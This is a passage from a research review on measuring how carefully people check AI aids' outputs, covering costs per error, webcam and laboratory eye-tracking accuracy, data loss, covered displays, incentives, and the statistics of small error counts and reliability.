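Companies can also count later repairs to look for errors that reviewers missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tried this at a company that had told its staff to double their output. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of submitting an AI-written change than within a week of submitting other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier. The data did not show whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something else. To test whether hurried reviews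 let more bugs through, a company would have to trace each fix back to the lines that caused the problem, then look up how long the reviewer had spent on them.

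## What the measurements cost and how they change behaviour

A software company's systems already record review times and later repairs, so this data costs little to collect. Recording what people looked at or opened costs much more, and some recording methods also change how people check.

### Paying for one wrong answer

Manzey and colleagues paid each of the 56 students in their first AutoCAMS experiment €70 for two 4.5-hour sessions, the first of which was for training. The 42 students who had an aid each received only one wrong diagnosis. Pay for all the students totalled €3,920, or about €218 for each of the 18 errors the students made. In the second experiment, fewer students erred, and pay came to €560 per error.

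Online experiments are far cheaper. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers reviewed figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Each worker received £1.95 for reviewing ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong, so each wrong figure that counted cost about 49p in pay. But the researchers recorded only answers and times, and the table containing the correct figure was in full view, so they couldn't tell which cells a worker had read.

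### Accuracy and lost data in eye tracking

An eye tracker needs calibration, in which the participant looks at points in known positions so that the software can learn to convert images of the eyes into places on the screen. Researchers give the remaining error as an angle. Its size on the screen is

$$\text{error on the screen} = \text{viewing distance} \times \tan(\text{angular error})$$

At a distance of 60 cm, the 0.5° error of a good laboratory tracker is about half a centimetre.

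Webcam eye trackers are less accurate than laboratory ones. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested their company's webcam tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people at home. They also ran the same procedure with WebGazer, a free tracker that many researchers use. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* compared a laboratory tracker with another webcam system.

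| Tracker | Average error | Error on a screen 60 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, good conditions | 0.5° | 0.5 cm |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.3° | 2.4 cm |
| Chiasm, after a three-minute game | 3.6° | 3.8 cm |
| Webcam in the autonomous-vehicle study | 4.2° | 4.4 cm |
| WebGazer, just after calibration | 4.3° | 4.5 cm |

Some of the increase in error in Chiasm came before the game, when the researchers replaced pulsating targets with still ones. People with glasses had larger errors throughout, averaging almost 5 cm after the game. With errors of this size, a webcam could usually show whether someone was looking at a chatbot's answer or at a page on the other half of the screen, but not reliably which of four small gauges they were reading.

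Less accurate gaze data also make differences between groups harder to detect. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (Lau and Kasneci, 2026), a review of 40 studies, reports that webcam experiments reproduce well-known effects at 40% to 60% of their laboratory size. An effect half as large takes about four times as many participants to detect. Online recruitment can provide the extra participants; the autonomous-vehicle study had 16 people in the laboratory and 1,276 online.

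Even laboratory eye trackers lose data. *Initial and Sustained Attentional Bias Toward Emotional Faces* reports average losses of 6% to 7% of samples with a research-grade tracker. *Preventing late corrections reveals anticipatory motor control* reports an average loss of 18.5%, although the researchers restrained participants' heads.

Researchers sometimes have to discard a participant's whole recording. Several studies in the review *Eye-Tracking and Borderline Personality Disorder* excluded 10% to 25% of their participants for technical reasons. The share can vary greatly even between experiments that use the same model of eye tracker. The three experiments in *Calendar Horizon as a Boundary Affordance* excluded 18 of 52, 1 of 42 and 7 of 37 people.

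Cheap trackers can lose much more data. When student pilots supervised simulated drones on a crowded screen, a tracker that sold for under $500 failed to record both eyes in about 58% of samples. With a new group, the researchers stopped the task about every seven minutes to check each pilot's position and the tracker's accuracy, and the loss was about 27%. They suspected that scanning a large screen made the pilots move out of the tracker's range. If so, the tracker may lose the most data from the people who look around most, making careful checkers seem less careful than they are.

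### Comparing the methods

Pay and equipment are only part of the cost, because researchers also have to turn each record into a measure of checking.

| Record | Preparation | What the record misses | Work afterwards | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory gaze | Tracker, calibration and usually a supervisor | Periods when the tracker loses the eyes | Identifying fixations and outlining areas of the display | Moderate: eye movements and pupil size |
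| Webcam gaze | Participant's own camera and calibration | The same, plus looks at small targets | The same, with larger areas | High: the camera can see the face and the room |
| Covered readings | A purpose-built display and often training | Whether people took in what they opened | Listing the readings needed for each fault | Low: only actions within the task |
| Browser log | An extension or built-in search panel | Other devices and memory | Deciding which actions were checks | High: searches and pages can be private |
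| Decision time | Almost none | What people did with the time | Separating reading, waiting and distraction | Low |

Browser logs also have missing data, which forced Liu and colleagues to leave out up to 17 of their 77 participants in a task.

Privacy safeguards can limit what researchers learn. Lau and Kasneci told participants that the system stored only gaze data, not video or audio, so nobody can later watch the video to find out why a recording was poor. A browser extension that runs all day might record searches about an illness or a debt. People who refuse to install it may use AI differently from those who agree, so the results may not apply to them.

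### What covering the raw data does

Uncovering a reading takes more effort than glancing at a visible one, which may change how people check. In *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011) tested how much this matters with 78 students who chose between pairs of gambles. Eight cells on the screen showed the possible payments and their probabilities. One group saw all eight cells while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. A second group opened each covered cell by looking at it, and a third by moving the mouse over it.

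| | Open display | Covered, opened by gaze | Covered, opened by mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells viewed | 91.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Looks per choice | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Share of looks that returned to an earlier cell | 49% | 31% | 38% |
| Average length of a look | 0.27 s | 0.47 s | 0.57 s |

Students with covered cells viewed more cells than students with the open display, but went back to them less often. The difference in cells viewed may be partly an artefact, because students with the open display could read some cells out of the corner of their eye. Only the group using the mouse took longer to decide, so the delay seems to come from moving the mouse rather than from the covers.

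A measure like AVIS, which counts the needed readings someone opened, could therefore be higher when readings are covered than when they are visible, while a count of repeated looks would be lower. However, the students had no aid, and eight cells are quick to open. Covers may discourage checking when checking takes more work. AutoCAMS students completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the hardest, although the hardest faults were also harder to understand.

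It is unclear whether covers change people's decisions. The three groups' choices did not differ reliably overall, but an older comparison of mouse and eye tracking, which used gambles and apartment choices, did find differences. To learn whether covers make people miss more or fewer of an aid's errors, researchers would have to give people the same error-prone aid with covered or uncovered readings and track their gaze in both cases.

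### Making it harder to disagree

Researchers can also change the results by making one answer more work than the other. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong.

Checking took the same effort in both groups, but reporting an error took more effort in one group, so some workers in that group may have noticed a mistake and accepted it to avoid the typing. Studies that ask people to explain each rejection but not each acceptance may likewise increase the acceptance they are trying to measure.

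### Reminders and waiting times

Most experiments in this field encourage checking. Manzey and colleagues warned their students to check the aid's diagnoses, and Lyell and colleagues told theirs to always double-check the alerts. In the dashboard experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, such a warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people visited in the first task.

A search panel next to a chatbot's answer probably has a similar effect, since it makes searching easy and reminds people that they can. Everyone in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues had such a panel, so we can't tell how much it increased searching. Such panels may be one reason people check sources much more often in experiments than in ordinary use.

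Minimum reading times, like the one in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, may lead people to read more. Attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless participants, probably raise the average amount of checking, because they remove people who check little and suggest to the rest that someone is watching. Eye trackers can interrupt the task. Some of Lau and Kasneci's participants complained that reminders to reposition their heads had covered the interviewer on the screen.

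If everyone in an experiment receives the same reminder, researchers can still compare the groups, unless the reminder has already brought most people close to the maximum rate of checking. The average rate is a much less reliable guide to how often people check at work.

### Do paid workers hurry?

Online workers usually receive a fixed payment, so they earn more per hour if they hurry. The workers studied by Beck and colleagues averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each of the others, or about nine minutes in total. They earned roughly £12.80 an hour, excluding time spent on the instructions.

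There was little sign that many workers hurried. Their accuracy varied greatly with the difficulty of the table, which would not have happened if most had clicked at random. Offering 75p extra to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The time workers spent on the task had almost no direct correlation with accuracy, but those who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers had adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

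Online participants may also put in less effort because of the aid. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Excluding the fastest participants as careless might therefore remove some of the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

### How little 18 errors can tell us

In the first AutoCAMS experiment with varied levels of automation, 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not completed their checks. That is 39%, but another 18 errors could easily have given a different share. A common formula for the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

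$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed share of errors with incomplete checks, $n$ is the number of errors, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $p = 7/18$ and $n = 18$, the interval runs from about 20% to 61%. Software that forced people to complete every check might prevent at most a fifth of such errors, or as many as three fifths. Adding the second experiment gives 13 incomplete checks among 29 errors and an interval from 28% to 62%, which is not much narrower.

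Researchers would need around 90 errors to estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. At the first experiment's error rate, collecting them would take 210 people with an aid, 1,890 hours in total and €14,700 in pay. At the second experiment's lower error rate, it would take 720 people and about €50,000.

Including more failures per person would be cheaper, but two errors by the same person tell us less than errors by two people. If each of $n$ people faces $m$ failures, and the results of any two failures for the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth roughly

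$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 20 people, five failures each and a correlation of 0.25, the 100 trials are worth about 50.

People also learn from failures. In the missed-alarm experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most students who had not experienced missed alarms before overlooked the first one, but few overlooked the second. Averaging the two results would hide this shift from trust to wariness.

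Researchers could reduce this learning by not telling people when they have missed an error. But then only people who catch an error learn that the aid can fail. They may check more afterwards and catch later errors too, so a small initial difference between people could grow during the experiment. The safest solution is to show each person only one failure and recruit more people, which is practical only when the task is short and needs little training.

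### Checks that leave no trace

Unlike an AutoCAMS diagnosis, a chatbot's answer rarely has a fixed list of facts that would confirm it. For example, if a chatbot says that a museum opens at ten, charges €12 and admits students free, a user could check all three claims on the museum's website, in a recent leaflet or by phone. Researchers can plant one false claim and list the pages that would expose it. This gives a useful measure of checking for the planted error, but not for the chatbot's other errors.

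Users may receive different answers to the same question. If one user gets a correct answer and another gets a wrong one, they may check different amounts because of the answers rather than their habits. Researchers can avoid this by showing everyone the same prepared answer, but then people can't ask follow-up questions. Researchers can instead save every answer and judge later whether it was correct. If 100 people receive 20 answers each, and each answer takes three minutes to judge, this adds 100 hours of work.

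Some checks happen outside the recorded browser. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the built-in panel missed about a third of the searches by participants without an uncertainty display, if those participants reported their searches accurately. Researchers could ask participants to put their phones away, but this would prevent some checks instead of recording them.

Checks made by asking a second language model are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose the first model gives 100 wrong answers and the second repeats 60 of them. A person who checks every answer this way and trusts any agreement will still accept 60 errors. If each question to the second model is logged as a check, this person will have a perfect score for checking. Researchers need to record the second model's answer as well as whether the person asked it.

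People who check an AI's answer from memory leave no record of doing so. Researchers can test what people know before showing them the AI's answer, but the test may prompt them to compare their own answer with the AI's. Researchers can avoid this by having a separate group answer without AI or any other source. This shows how many people in general know the answer, but not whether a particular user did.

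### Are some people consistently careful?

A company might want to use checking records to decide who needs training. This makes sense only if people who check little today also tend to check little next month.

People can be quite consistent within a single session. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, each of the 308 participants received four replies with links, and people opened a source for about 26% of these replies. Of the participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one for all four replies. If everyone had the same 26% chance each time, we would expect about 93 people never to open a source and one or two to open one every time.

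Other measures are less consistent. Among the medical students studied by Lyell and colleagues, differences between people explained only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading the handbook. If we treat this as the correlation $\rho$ between any two scenarios for the same person, the reliability of an average over $k$ scenarios is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

We would expect two averages for the same people to correlate at 0.23 if each is based on one scenario, and at 0.64 if each is based on six. To reach 0.8, a researcher would need about 14 scenarios per person.

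There is less evidence over longer periods. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI among 1,230 of their workers a week before the task, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors. Their errors were therefore related to something about them that lasted at least a week, but the researchers did not measure whether their checking was stable. Circumstances also matter, since the students in the Berlin sleep experiment checked more completely when tired.

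There seems to be no good evidence that people who check one kind of aid carefully also check others carefully, and the little there is suggests they don't. Developers who told Wu and colleagues that they reviewed AI-written code carefully were about as likely as other developers to approve an agent's actions without close review. These were self-reports, and both tasks involved software. A proper test would log how the same people check two different aids, then repeat the measurements some months later.
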